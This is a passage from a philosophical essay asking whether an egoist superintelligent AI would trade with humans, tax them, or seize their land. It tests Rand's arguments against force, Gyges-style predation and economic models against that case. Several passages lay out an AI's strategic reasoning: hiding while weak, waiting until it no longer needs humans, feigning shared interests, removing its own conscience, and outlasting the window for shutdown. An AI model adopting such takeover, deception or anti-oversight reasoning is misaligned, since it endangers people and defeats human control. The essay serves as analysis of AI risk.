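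Grace accepts that humans, unlike ants, may eventually be able to do nothing that the stronger party can't do better. She thinks humans might still have some niche uses for a while after AIs become very powerful.

### Whether AI labor stays scarce

In the worked example, the AI buys meals because its hours are limited, but an AI that can copy itself can add more hours. Martin Ford (2009), in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines*, compares this to a farmer who owns both tractors and oxen. If tractors were scarce, the farmer would use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to the oxen. But the farmer can buy as many tractors as the farm needs, and must do so to keep up with other farmers. A brain surgeon who is also a fine cook has good reason to hire a cook, unless a machine can do both jobs and the surgeon can make another one.

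A commenter on Ford's post objected that this was mathematically impossible, because trade depends on relative prices, not on how fast anyone works. The worked example shows that each was partly right. Suppose the AI can run another copy of itself for 10 parts an hour in chips and energy. The copy makes 50 meals in that hour, so two meals now cost the AI 0.4 of a part. The human can make a whole part alone in an hour and won't spend that hour cooking for less, so they don't trade.

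But the new copy could also make 100 parts an hour, so as long as running one cost only 10, the AI would keep adding copies, and its demand would drive up the price of chips and energy. It would stop only when one more copy cost about as much to run as it produced. At that point a meal would cost the AI 2 parts again, and the human could get work again. But the human also needs energy, and perhaps the land under the power plants, and these would now be far more expensive. Comparative advantage therefore survives copying, but copying makes it more likely that wages won't cover a person's upkeep, or that the AI has a better use for the resources the person lives on.

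The best defense of human labor depends on what stays scarce. Smith argues that AI is limited by computing power, which humans don't need to think or work. Suppose an AI could use the same computing power to produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce only $200. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. In Smith's view, cheaper and more plentiful computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it, raising the opportunity cost of using it for lesser jobs.

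Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool to illustrate the same reasoning. It divides tasks between groups of humans and AIs, and the humans have useful work even when the AIs are much better at everything. Krier acknowledged that this isn't enough to ensure that people flourish and that they would also have to rely on other mechanisms.

Smith also states the conditions his argument depends on. Computing power is a limit specific to AI, but people need energy too. If more energy were all it took to get more computing power, the owners of AIs could bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He hopes other bottlenecks will prevent this, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. If they don't, he expects governments to step in. When he republished the essay in 2026, he presented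 it as an argument for some legal limit on data centers, so that they never take too much of the energy and land people need.

These conditions are unlikely to hold for an egoist AI. A superintelligence would work to remove bottlenecks in chip-making, and a government can limit data centers only if it can enforce the limit against whoever runs them. Smith also assumed throughout that humans own the AIs and receive the profits, and he listed among his worries the possibility that AIs would successfully demand ownership of themselves. The argument fits AI as a tool much better than AI as a trading partner with its own interests.

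### Wages when AI can do all work

Economists have begun to model what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. The simplest results depend on whether AI replaces human work or makes it more productive. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) finds that human wages fall relative to the earnings of AI in the first case and hold steady or rise in the second. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), once AI becomes the cheaper way to do a kind of work, its price sets the price of that work. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts that wages will stagnate or collapse as the stock of AI capital grows. Under its wage formula alone, human pay would rise with the amount of AI labor, so the collapse comes from the further assumption that firms will start to replace people with AI.

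In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do any work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power is finite at any time but grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

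In Restrepo's model, people don't keep any of the bottleneck work to themselves, although Ricardo's theory might suggest they would. The number of people is fixed, so any essential job that only people did would hold back everything else, and computers would have to take it up too. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialize completely. A country that is large enough makes both goods and sets their relative price. The AI in the worked example is in that position, because one human can't cook all the meals it wants.

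People in Restrepo's model can still find jobs, but nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, and average wages are higher than before AI could do all work. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of total income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, today's whole population would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the world's thinking power.

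Fortune (2026) reported the more hopeful side of this, that much human work may never be important enough to automate. But Restrepo's reason is that so many people are already available to do this work, at such low wages, that replacing them isn't worth the computing power. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage is fully consistent with a world in which people keep a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their present pay.

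In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of the argument that an AI would trade with ants. Restrepo's model describes the terms of such a trade well, but it leaves out the reasons an AI might have for not trading. The people in the model use up nothing that computers need, so keeping them alive has no opportunity cost. The model also assumes a competitive market in which everyone receives what their work adds to output and nobody can take it from them.

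Competition weakens the case for peace because it can leave the AIs with no gain from trade. Where people and computers do the same work in Restrepo's model, a person's wage equals the full cost of replacing that person, so the computers' owner gains nothing by hiring anyone. Similarly, if many AIs competed to buy meals in the worked example, they would bid the price up to 2 parts. The human would earn the maximum of 4 parts an hour, and the AIs would save nothing. A single AI without competitors could hold the price near half a part and keep almost all the gain, but that gain would be only 3 parts an hour, compared with the 10 it could get from the land.

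## Whether a looter destroys what he lives on

The comparison between trading with a human and taking the human's land left out what the AI would lose by using force. Rand thought the loss always exceeded the gain, because looters destroy what they live on.

### What counts as initiating force

Rand's ban on initiating force covers groups and governments as well as individuals. She used the example of a robbery to distinguish initiating force from retaliating. The robber kills to gain wealth, but a victim who kills the robber is no richer afterwards. Wright reads the rule as holding outside organized societies too, so it would still apply to an AI that no court could reach.

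Wright sorts the acts that Rand counted as force, the simplest being attacking and confining people. Threats count too, because the victim complies out of fear of violence, whereas people accept a bargain for the value of what the other side offers. Rand also included property crimes such as theft, trespass, fraud and breach of contract. An AI would therefore break the rule if it killed people, ordered them to work, took their farms or cheated them out of their savings. A harder case is an AI that dimmed the sun by building solar collectors in space, without touching any person or anyone's property. Wright holds that property crimes are a kind of force because they undermine the victim's efforts to stay alive, and by that reasoning dimming the sun should probably count too.

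### The parasite argument

Someone has to produce whatever a looter takes. Rand inferred that people who rob, cheat or enslave others survive only because their victims think and work, and that looters destroy these victims and then themselves. She compared looters to an animal that tries to live like a plant, standing still and waiting for the soil to feed it, and starves. She thought that people who gave up reason and preyed on producers might get what they wanted for a moment, but not for a lifetime. As evidence she offered "any criminal or any dictatorship", but she didn't discuss a particular case.

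Rand gave further reasons against looting in passages collected in the Ayn Rand Institute's *physical force*. She argued that loot attracts other looters, who steal it in turn, so the most brutal end up with it, and that people who rule by force live in constant fear of plots and assassination. These dangers come from rivals, not from the ruin of the victims, so they would matter to an AI only if it had rivals strong enough to threaten it.

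The philosopher Michael Huemer answers in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* that a tribe can live by hunting buffalo. Depending on the buffalo doesn't make hunting them a bad strategy, as long as there will still be buffalo to hunt. He grants that many criminals and dictators die early, but he sees no reason to think that people in the US government, most of whom Rand would have regarded as looters, die younger than businessmen. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2015) summarizes a similar objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick: not everyone could live as a parasite, but some people could, perhaps for their whole lives.

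In a 1977 letter to Nozick, published on the website Check Your Premises, the Objectivist philosopher Harry Binswanger defended a version of the argument that doesn't depend on when parasites die. He wrote that morality consists of principles that apply to everyone, because all people have the same basic means of survival. So if two people live by fundamentally different principles, at least one must be wrong. That must be the parasite, because his principles work only if other people live by different ones.

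An egoist may wonder why this matters, since not everyone can be a dentist either, and that doesn't make dentistry bad for dentists. Binswanger could reply that dentists, unlike parasites, live by the same basic principle as their patients, which is to produce and trade. But the reply doesn't explain what the parasite loses by living on a principle that others can't share. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that makes everything it uses, because its way of life wouldn't depend on others living differently.

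### The selective looter

A thief who steals a farmer's seed corn ends the harvests, but one who takes a tenth of every crop may eat for life. Wright reports an objection of this kind from the philosopher Eric Mack, who argued in 2013 that Rand had assumed looters use force without regard to the consequences. Looters who chose their targets carefully, and left their victims able and willing to produce, would have a much more viable way to live. (Economists have built formal models of how much such a looter should take.)

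Wright replies that Mack overlooks the "internal logic" of force. People use force, Wright argues, to avoid answering other people's reasons or exposing their own to criticism. Force is therefore a flight from reality, and those who use it will resist any limits on it. A careful looter would have to respect the facts, but Wright thinks looters refuse to discuss and persuade because they can't tolerate that kind of thinking.

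This plausibly describes many tyrants, who frighten their advisers and then stop hearing bad news. But a looter can refuse to argue with his victims and still think. A rancher doesn't reason with cattle, yet may keep meticulous records of their health. An AI could study people just as carefully, and if it felt no guilt or envy, it would have no need to avoid the facts.

Wright also considers modern welfare states, which are coercive by Rand's standards but haven't crippled innovation. He suggests that Greece and Spain show where such policies lead. Denmark and Sweden count against this view, since both tax more heavily than Spain and are considerably richer.

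His more basic reply is that people who ask whether looting pays already assume that the loot is good for the looter. For Rand, something is a value to a person only as part of a way of acting that can sustain that person's life, so its value depends partly on how the person got it. One can't count stolen money as a benefit before asking whether theft is a good way to get it.

The economist David Friedman, in *Objectivism*, finds this sort of claim puzzling, because money obtained by fraud buys as much food and medical care as honest money. Similarly, stolen electricity would run an AI's processors as well as electricity it had paid for. Wright correctly says that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, but he still has to show that a life that includes some theft can't sustain itself, which Mack disputes.

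### Force and the victim's mind

In *Atlas Shrugged*, Galt argues that a highwayman who demands "your money or your life" is really demanding "your mind or your life", and that nobody can have one without the other. As Wright reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People survive, and create everything of value, by forming their own judgments and acting on them.
2. Force makes its victims act against their judgment or stop judging.
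3. So force damages the source of whatever its user hopes to get.
4. So people who live by force undermine what they rely on, which is irrational.

Step 2 covers two kinds of threat. Rand held that a threat "negates" the victim's thinking when it demands an action and "paralyzes" it when it demands a belief. A traveler who hands over a purse at gunpoint can still think, but that thinking no longer determines what happens to the purse. Someone who must accept a religious doctrine or go to prison can't comply and also keep weighing the evidence for it.

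Rand believed that force interferes with thinking, and Wright stresses that this claim goes beyond incentives. If the only problem were that people produce less when someone takes the proceeds, a ruler could solve it by taking less.

How much a person loses this way by using force depends on what he wants. A man with a gun can make someone dig a ditch, but forcing someone to make a discovery is harder, because the gunman doesn't know what to demand and can't easily tell whether a captive scientist is really trying. There are exceptions, such as the Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev, who designed a successful bomber while he was Stalin's prisoner.

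A superintelligence would in any case think better than its victims, so it would lose little if fear made them stupid.

Friedman attacks step 4. He accepts that force makes it harder for victims to use reason to preserve their lives. But the coercer isn't defying that fact, because he is trying to preserve his own life, not his victim's. On Wright's reconstruction, Rand's answer is that the coercer needs the ability he is damaging. This works well against a slaveholder, who needs the slaves to go on working. It works poorly against a highwayman, who may rob each traveler only once, and not at all against someone who would be just as well off if the victims disappeared.

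Rand's argument is stronger against people who use force for the victim's own good. She compared them to someone who gives a man a picture gallery and cuts out his eyes. The argument applies to an AI that ran people's lives to make them happy, since people who can't act on their own judgment may be unable to value what it gives them. It doesn't apply to an egoist AI that only wanted their land, because that AI wouldn't be trying to give them anything.

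In *From Defiant Egoist to Submissive Citizen*, a review of the book that contains Wright's essay, Roderick Long (2020) raises a more general problem. Force paralyzes the victim's mind, if anyone's, but an egoist needs to know what force does to the person who uses it. Wright also holds that force, unlike ordinary natural obstacles, keeps people from concentrating on their long-term goals. Long doubts that force differs in this way, because someone frantic about a tax bill and someone frantic about the rent are equally distracted, although Rand would have blamed force only in the case of the tax bill.

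Long's main objection seems decisive against the argument as it stands. Harm to the victim's mind gives an egoist a reason to hold back only if it also harms the egoist. It might, if the egoist needs what the victim produces, but then force is wrong only as long as the need lasts. Long thinks that people who live by intimidation are worse off, because dealing with others by reason is part of a fully human life. But that is a claim about the looter's own character, and it would hold even if the victim's mind were unharmed.

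### The sanction of the victim

Rand also thought that looters succeed only because their victims accept a moral code that justifies taking from them. She called this acceptance the "sanction of the victim" and blamed it on altruism, which for her meant the doctrine that people should sacrifice themselves for others. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, Galt says he saw that evil was "impotent" and that its only weapon was "the willingness of the good to serve it".

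*Atlas Shrugged* is largely about people who withdraw this sanction. New Ideal's *No Tributes to Caesar* recounts how Hank Rearden and Dagny Taggart spend much of the book working under ever harsher demands because they assume that the looters, like them, want to live. Dagny will accept any terms that let her keep her railroad. Her friend Francisco d'Anconia, who has already joined the strike, asks whether she thinks the looters' need of her will protect her. She and Rearden eventually conclude that the looters don't value even their own lives, and stop working for them.

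Wright treats this as Rand's deepest objection to living off others. He writes that a society of productive people confident of their right to their own lives would have "no problem making crime a bad bargain". It also wouldn't accept legal expropriation by the state, so looters would fail even in the short term.

Moral confidence works by making people willing to fight back or stop work, so it achieves little when neither hurts the looter. It can matter, because a few officials can't run a country if everyone ignores them, and people who feel guilty about what they own may not defend it. But a people can be sure of its right to its land and still lose it to a better-armed invader. Dagny's strike works because the looters can't run a railroad, whereas an AI that could run one better than she does would lose little if she quit.

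The argument is stronger while an AI still depends on people for power, chips and repairs. It could then gain a great deal by convincing them that they owed it obedience, or that standing in its way would be selfish. People who rejected these claims could switch off existing data centers or refuse to build more. They would need to do so early, because their refusal would no longer harm the AI much once it could maintain and defend itself.

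### A looter that can produce

Rand divided people into producers and looters, but a capable AI could be both. It might seize a valley once and then live for centuries on what it built there. It would have used force without becoming a parasite, because its later output wouldn't depend on the people it had driven out. It also wouldn't have to resemble the villains of *Atlas Shrugged*, who can't produce and don't really want to live.

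Such an AI might want only the ground people live on and the sunlight that falls there, neither of which a human mind produced. An Objectivist could repeat Reisman's point that matter becomes a resource only when somebody finds a use for it, but the AI could find the uses itself. The AI would also owe its existence to human producers, who built its chips and wrote the texts it learned from. This might be a reason for gratitude, but Rand argues that looters ruin their future by destroying the people they depend on, and the AI would no longer depend on humans.

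When the looter is an AI, the parasite argument therefore counts most against taxing people and least against seizing everything they have, even though seizure is much worse for them. An AI that lived partly on people's output would have to keep them healthy and willing to work, but one that seized everything wouldn't need them to produce anything again. The argument about the mind leads to the same result, since killing people destroys their minds completely, but a looter who had no further use for them loses nothing by it.

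The AI might underestimate how much it needed people. Making advanced chips takes thousands of suppliers and a good deal of know-how that nobody has written down. If the AI wiped out its suppliers and then found that something was missing, it might have no way to get it back. A prudent AI would therefore first make sure that it could run everything without human help, perhaps for many years. This gives it a good reason to wait, but only until it has confirmed that it can manage without people.

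### Whether the victims could complain

If force is wrong because it is irrational, looters seem to wrong only themselves. Wright answers that they wrong their victims too, because everyone has an interest in a certain kind of social life, and force violates the principles that make the benefits of that life possible. Galt's ban on force has a similar condition, since he says it holds "so long as men desire to live together".

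Wright then considers what would follow if the good of those who initiate force somehow required the sacrifice of their victims. In that case, he writes, "perhaps the latter would have no basis to complain." He doesn't think human beings are like this, because their good requires production and trade. But an AI might be. If it gained nothing from living among people, it would not share the common interest on which their complaint rests.

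Wright's condition is demanding, because an AI could gain by sacrificing people without needing to. An AI that could buy the valley or settle in space wouldn't need to sacrifice anyone, even if seizing the valley required fewer resources. A defender of Rand could say that the people there would still have a complaint against the AI if it took the valley.

Binswanger's letter makes this defense harder to maintain. He argues that life leaves no "spare time", so every choice either helps or harms it, and that anything that takes more from a person's life than it adds is destructive. By that standard, an AI that paid for what it could safely take would be harming itself, and its own good would require it to take the valley. A defender would have to show that taking the valley would harm the AI in some way, however weak its victims were.

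Many people will think the inhabitants of the valley have a complaint no matter what the AI's good requires. Huemer uses a similar reaction to argue against egoism in general. He writes that if egoism were true, you should torture and kill 500 people whenever it would bring you a net benefit worth a dime, and he takes it as obvious that you should not.

Wright's condition would also apply in reverse. If people and an AI had no common interest in living together, and people could survive only by destroying the AI while it was still weak, the AI would have no basis to complain either. An AI that foresaw this would want people to believe it shared such an interest, whether or not it did.

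## The prudent predator and the case for acting on principle

The prudent predator is an egoist who generally respects other people's rights but violates them whenever doing so benefits him. He might hold a job, keep his promises and steal only when the gain is large and he is almost certain to get away with it. The argument that looters destroy what they live on hardly applies to him, because he earns most of his living and leaves his victims able to earn theirs. To answer him, an Objectivist has to show that even an occasional, successful theft is bad for the thief.

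### The ring of Gyges

Plato raised this problem in the *Republic* in the fourth century BC. One of the speakers, Plato's brother Glaucon, tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd, whom later writers call Gyges, uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon asks what reason a just man would have to act differently if he owned such a ring.

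Glaucon also offers a theory of why people value justice. They would like to wrong others without being punished, but they care more about not suffering wrongs they can't avenge. Most of them are too weak to wrong others and avoid being wronged themselves, so they agree not to wrong each other. Glaucon adds that a man who could safely wrong others would be mad to accept such an agreement.

A superintelligence might have that power. The shepherd needed a ring because he couldn't have taken the throne openly. An AI that was still weak might also have to act in secret, but it wouldn't need to hide once nobody could stop it.

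### Huemer's homeless man

Huemer applied the problem to Rand's ethics with an example that Conjectures and Refutations' *Philosophical thought experiments* (2015) quotes. In an imaginary society, law and custom allow people to kill the homeless, and a homeless man is in your way. Huemer expects egoists to look for ways that killing him could hurt your interests. The man might one day find a job and become your client, or his friends might take revenge. So Huemer stipulates that none of this will happen. If you still think it would be wrong to kill the man, he argues, you don't really believe that only your own good matters.

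Huemer returned to the problem in *Egoism and Prudent Predation* (2004), published in a journal devoted to Rand's work. His critique of "The Objectivist Ethics" describes two ways Objectivists can avoid admitting that theft might benefit the thief. They can say that theft always carries some risk of punishment, and nobody can prove them wrong because nobody knows how to calculate that risk. Or they can say that the theft wouldn't serve the thief's *rational* interest, or his life "qua man". Huemer calls these expressions "fudge words", because Rand never defined them precisely enough for anyone to test her claims.

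Conjectures and Refutations replies that nobody could be in the position Huemer describes. To know that the homeless man will never be of use to you, you would have to predict what he will learn and what other people will learn from him. Some of that knowledge would eventually reach you, so you would also have to predict your own future discoveries, which is impossible because predicting a discovery would mean you had already made it.

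This seems right about what we can know, but it doesn't settle what to do. People act on estimates all the time, and you are equally ignorant of whether the man will one day harm you. The argument does support caution about irreversible acts. Even a superintelligence can't foresee its own discoveries, and it might learn in a hundred years that humans were valuable for a reason it had never considered. That possibility would be a reason not to exterminate them, but not a reason to let them keep their land, or to keep eight billion of them alive when a few thousand would preserve the option.

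### Judging single acts

Objectivists also reply that a rational egoist doesn't decide case by case. Many moral theories judge actions by how well they promote some goal. On some of these theories, a rule such as "don't steal" is only a rule of thumb, which you may break when you can see that breaking it would promote the goal better. Rand's ethics has a goal too, the agent's own life, but she denied that anyone can see this. As Wright presents her view, the argument runs roughly as follows:

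1. What matters to an egoist is how an action bears on his whole life.
2. Nobody can find this out by inspecting the action on its own.
3. People can find out what a human life requires in general, by studying human nature.
4. So an egoist should judge an action by whether it fits a way of living that meets those requirements, and not by its particular effects.

The philosopher Tara Smith similarly writes in *Egoism without Permission* (2024) that the means to happiness are far from self-evident, which is why selfishness requires a moral code. This makes a good deal of sense, since a smoker who judged every cigarette on its own would never find one worth refusing.

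In *Debate*, an exchange of essays on Rand's theory of rights, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski and Hicks disagree about whether such an argument is enough. Zwolinski points out that if you have a right against me, egoism requires that my duty to respect it rest on *my* good. Yet people often seem to gain by violating rights in small ways, such as by keeping a lost wallet, lying on a résumé or littering on someone else's land. Guilt or punishment may sometimes outweigh the gain. Zwolinski thinks that whether they always do is an empirical question, and that neither Rand nor her followers have given sufficient reason to believe that they always do.

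Stephen Hicks replies that people need principles because they can't survive by instinct or by acting on the spur of the moment. A rational person can recognize that other people have the same general needs and that everyone will be better off if everyone respects certain principles. He can then see that these principles are right for others for the same reasons they are right for him. But Hicks adds that he hasn't yet answered whether to be a selective predator, and that applying Rand's principles takes practical wisdom. Tara Smith takes a similar position. According to New Ideal's *Tara Smith Defends Ayn Rand's Morality of Selfishness on Philosophy Podcast*, she responded to thought experiments about profitable vice by stressing both consistent principles and sensitivity to context.

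A prudent predator could agree with nearly all of this. He accepts that people do better when they generally respect each other's rights, and he pays close attention to context. He can also act on a principle, such as stealing only when the gain is large and the risk is tiny. His best reason to prefer a rule without exceptions is probably that people judge badly when their own interests are at stake. For example, someone who badly wants money can easily convince himself that nobody will miss it.

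A superintelligence might judge its own case better. Chess gives some idea of what happens to principles as foresight improves. Players learn maxims because they can't calculate every line to the end of the game. Computers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that can look up the answer doesn't need maxims there. Some maxims also turned out to be wrong. Chess writers long believed that a king and knight could often hold out against a king and two bishops, but a computer analysis of every such position in the 1980s showed that the bishops usually win. In more complicated positions, even the strongest programs still rely on estimates.

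The world is much more complicated than chess, so a superintelligence would still need general principles. But those principles would suit its own abilities, and they might not include a ban on initiating force against anyone. A narrower rule, such as never attacking anyone who could do it serious harm, might serve it better.

A defender could answer that even a superintelligence is fallible and that an AI with an enormously long life can't risk many mistakes. If each theft has one chance in a thousand of ending in disaster, an AI that commits a thousand of them has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. This is a reason for restraint, but a prudent AI would already have taken it into account. It would steal only when the gain was more than about a thousandth of the loss from a disaster, so it would pass up small thefts but still commit large ones. If its victims were too weak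 to cause a disaster, it might commit the small ones too.

### What stolen goods are worth

Wright also replies, as he did to Mack, that nobody can count loot as a gain before asking whether theft is a good way to get it. This reply doesn't depend on how well anyone can forecast, and it is most convincing when people want goods as proof of something. Wright gives the examples of a person who wants wealth to show that he is as good as the rich, and one who simply enjoys spoiling what others have achieved. Getting what they want would only worsen the flaws that made them want it.

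Many goods, however, are still useful when stolen. A runner may still run a very fast race in stolen shoes, even though stealing a medal wouldn't mean winning anything. The land and energy that an AI might take from people are like the shoes, since the AI could still use them.

The reply also comes close to arguing in a circle. For an egoist, theft is wrong only if it is bad for the thief. Wright answers that the thief gains nothing of value because he used immoral means. To avoid the circle, Wright relies on Rand's account of productiveness. But the prudent predator is productive on most days, so that account would also have to rule out his occasional thefts.

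Wright concedes that Rand didn't try to show free riders that morality is good for them as they are, with the values they already have. She told them that they had better change themselves if they wanted to live, but an AI in no danger of dying could ignore that warning.

### Self-esteem and independence

Objectivists also argue that predation damages the predator's character. Wright notes that Leonard Peikoff, Rand's closest philosophical associate, discussed the ban on force together with the moral virtues. On this view, initiating force is a fault in the person who does it, whatever happens to the victim. Cullyer's review of Tara Smith's 2006 book *Ayn Rand's Normative Ethics* describes the egoism Smith defends as "non-predatory" and as leaving room for genuine friendship.

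Much of the case rests on self-esteem. According to Wright, Rand thought that animals value themselves automatically but that people can come to loathe themselves. To have the self-esteem they need to live, they must act on principles they can honestly endorse. A predator who relies on deception also loses his independence. A character in *Atlas Shrugged* calls him a fool whose source of values is "the fools he succeeds in fooling". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has to keep up his pretenses and live in fear that others will see through them.

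Objectivists tend to cite famous criminals as evidence. New Ideal reports Tara Smith's view that the behavior of people like the financial fraudsters Bernie Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried is a recipe for misery. The Objective Standard asks whether Thomas Edison or Al Capone lived the more confident and secure life. But Madoff, Bankman-Fried and Capone all went to prison, so their lives don't show how a prudent predator would fare. Successful predators don't become famous for their predation, so nobody knows how miserable they are.

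In their Stanford entry, Badhwar and Long accept that vice often harms the wrongdoer psychologically but deny that it always does. Some people forget what they did or forgive themselves for it, and a small injustice can bring a great reward. In a post for Cato Unbound (2010), Badhwar went further and described prudent free riding as one way of reasoning well in order to survive.

The argument is weaker still for an AI. On Wright's account, people need a moral code to earn the self-esteem that animals have from birth. An AI whose training had fixed its goals might be more like one of Rand's animals, acting steadily for its own good and unable to loathe itself. Huemer observes that, on Rand's theory, people's emotions follow from the values they choose, so a person who chose predatory values would have nothing to feel guilty about. This is doubtful for humans, most of whom seem to have some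 natural sympathy for others, but it could be true of an AI.

Developers might try to give an AI something that worked like a conscience. But if the AI could alter itself, and guilt was the only way theft hurt it, it would have a selfish reason to remove the guilt. An Objectivist could compare this to a driver who disconnects the fuel gauge because he dislikes what it shows. The comparison works only if guilt correctly indicates that theft harms the thief, which is the point in dispute.

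The argument from independence applies mainly to predators who have to hide. An AI that openly seized a valley wouldn't be relying on anyone's ignorance, and afterwards it might depend on people less than an AI that traded with them.

### Glaucon's dilemma

These replies sometimes treat respect for rights as a way to get something else and sometimes as part of a good life. Long argues that both approaches have problems, a situation he calls "Glaucon's dilemma".

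If the ultimate goal is bare survival, virtue is a strategy for staying alive, and strategies have exceptions. Long compares virtue, on this view, to a GPS that usually shows the fastest route. You have no reason to follow it when you can see a newly opened street that it has missed. He made the same point in Cato Unbound: working for a living is normally a better plan than searching the gutter for discarded lottery tickets, but if you spot a winning ticket there, you have no reason to leave it.

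If the goal is flourishing, a full life as a rational being, then virtue can be part of the goal, as playing the notes is part of playing a sonata, and nobody can reach the goal without it. But Rand defended life as the ultimate value by pointing out that organisms must act to stay alive. That argument supports survival, which a thief can achieve, but doesn't show that one kind of life is better than another.

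Rand's texts support both readings, so it is hard to escape the dilemma by deciding what she meant. Long finds the idea of flourishing mostly in her novels, whose heroes refuse to cheat because it would be beneath them. In another post for Cato Unbound, Huemer quotes her essay "Causality Versus Duty", where she wrote that if a man doesn't choose to live, "nature will take its course". The alternative to living here seems to be death, not a poorer kind of life.

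Eric Mack made a related charge in *Problematic Arguments in Randian Ethics* (2003). He accused Rand and her followers of a "Shuffle", an illicit shift back and forth between causal and conceptual readings of claims such as "man's survival requires productive work". On the causal reading, people who don't produce will die. That would be important if true, but some thieves live to old age. On the conceptual reading, a life without productive work doesn't count as the survival of a *human being*. A thief's long life can't refute this, but the claim no longer gives him any reason to expect trouble.

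The philosopher Gregory Salmieri, who co-edited the book that contains Wright's essay, tries to avoid the dilemma by denying that a means to life must be separate from life. His example, which Long quotes, is photosynthesis, which produces chemical energy that a plant needs. A plant's survival consists of continuing a set of activities, and photosynthesis is one of them because it helps keep the plant alive. If virtue is like this, Salmieri needs no further argument to get from surviving to living well. He also rejects the distinction between causal and conceptual claims, which he regards as a version of the division between truths of fact and truths of meaning that he thinks Rand refuted.

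Long answers that the two cases aren't parallel. A plant that stops photosynthesizing dies, but a person doesn't die just by starting to use force. The Objective Standard had earlier defended a position like Salmieri's by pointing out that a plant sliced into a salad is no longer alive even though many of its cells are, and that a man in a coma has similarly lost a distinctively human life. But theft, unlike a coma, doesn't stop a person from reasoning altogether.

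Long's answer is even stronger for an AI. Computing is comparable to photosynthesis because it is both a means to an AI's survival and part of what that survival consists of. Respecting human property is not comparable, since an AI that stole people's electricity would keep computing and have more electricity to do it with.

Long has his own way out of the dilemma. He thinks that a life can be more or less human, just as one thing that has a size can be larger or smaller than another. In his view, the ability to reason explains far more about a human being than the ability to tune pianos does, so a life that expresses reason more fully is more human and has a stronger claim to be that person's goal. Long therefore thinks that people who live by intimidation are worse off by their own standards.

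This avoids Mack's charge, because Long openly makes a conceptual claim and doesn't promise that virtuous people will live longer. But it isn't clear that the argument works for an AI. The goal its makers trained it to pursue might explain most about an AI, with reasoning only a tool for pursuing that goal. Even if reason came first, the AI could reason fully in science and engineering without reasoning *with* humans. Long would have to show that failing to reason with them makes the AI's life less rational as a whole, even though it might have other AIs to talk to.

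### A good life for another kind of mind

Rand's standard of survival "qua man" is about human beings, but she also wrote of the life proper to a rational being, and an AI might be one. It is much harder to say what that life would be like for an AI. Huemer argues that Rand never gave a criterion for what is "proper". If it means whatever prolongs existence, the standard is bare survival again. If it means whatever suits a life proper to a rational being, the definition is circular. If it means something else, life is no longer the only standard of value. Rand's readers can partly fill this gap with a shared sense of a decent human life, but nobody has such a sense for an AI.

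The Stanford entry argues that justice and kindness wouldn't be virtues if they systematically led to disease and death, so even a virtue that is part of a good life must normally be good for the one who has it. Justice and kindness easily pass this test for humans, who need the trust of the people they live among. They might pass it for an AI too, because leaving humans alone probably wouldn't kill it. But if respecting people regularly left the AI worse off, it would be odd to call this respect a virtue on egoist grounds.

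An AI's good might also have little to do with survival. Huemer responds to Rand's example of the indestructible robot by imagining an immortal robot that loves several humans, has a passion for classical music and longs for philosophical knowledge. He thinks this robot would obviously have values. If he is right, an AI's good could include the well-being of people it cared about, and preying on them would be bad for it even if it could never die. But this protection would depend on the AI happening to care about people, and another AI might not.

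Rand's defenders could look for a firmer basis in her view that self-interest lies in production rather than consumption. In the answer about the wealthy entrepreneur that Wright quotes, she also said that every part of an organism atrophies if it doesn't function, the mind above all, and that a man who decides he no longer needs to create is "dead spiritually". If a superintelligence's self-interest also lay in production, it would gain little from living on what humans made, because it would want to make things itself. This picture is attractive and fits a highly capable mind better than the image of a thief does. But creating things takes materials and energy, and an AI could take these from others and still do real work of its own, like the runner in stolen shoes.

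A defender could then appeal to the AI's fallibility in another way. On Rand's account, agents can be mistaken about their own good, and even a superintelligence might not be certain that predation was harmless to it. Suppose it thought there was one chance in a thousand that Rand or Long was right and that preying on people would spoil its life. An AI that could reach the rest of the solar system would give up little by sparing humans to avoid that risk, but one still confined to the earth would give up much more.

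## When a dominant AI does best by trading, taxing or seizing

If an AI gave no weight to the chance that preying on people would spoil its life, it would choose among trading, taxing, seizing and leaving people alone by comparing what it would gain from each. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, because human rulers have often been far stronger than their subjects.

### Olson's stationary bandit

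In the 1920s, Chinese warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army Feng defeated. The economist Mancur Olson set out to explain this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

Olson explained that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so people who expect such raids produce little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only part of each harvest, because people who keep the rest go on planting. Olson called the settled bandit's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. A ruler who receives a third of any rise in national income will spend his own money on public order until the last dollar he spends raises that income by three dollars, of which he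 gets one back.

The same interest leads the ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would shrink output enough to lower his revenue. This interest also depends on how long he expects to rule. A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it.

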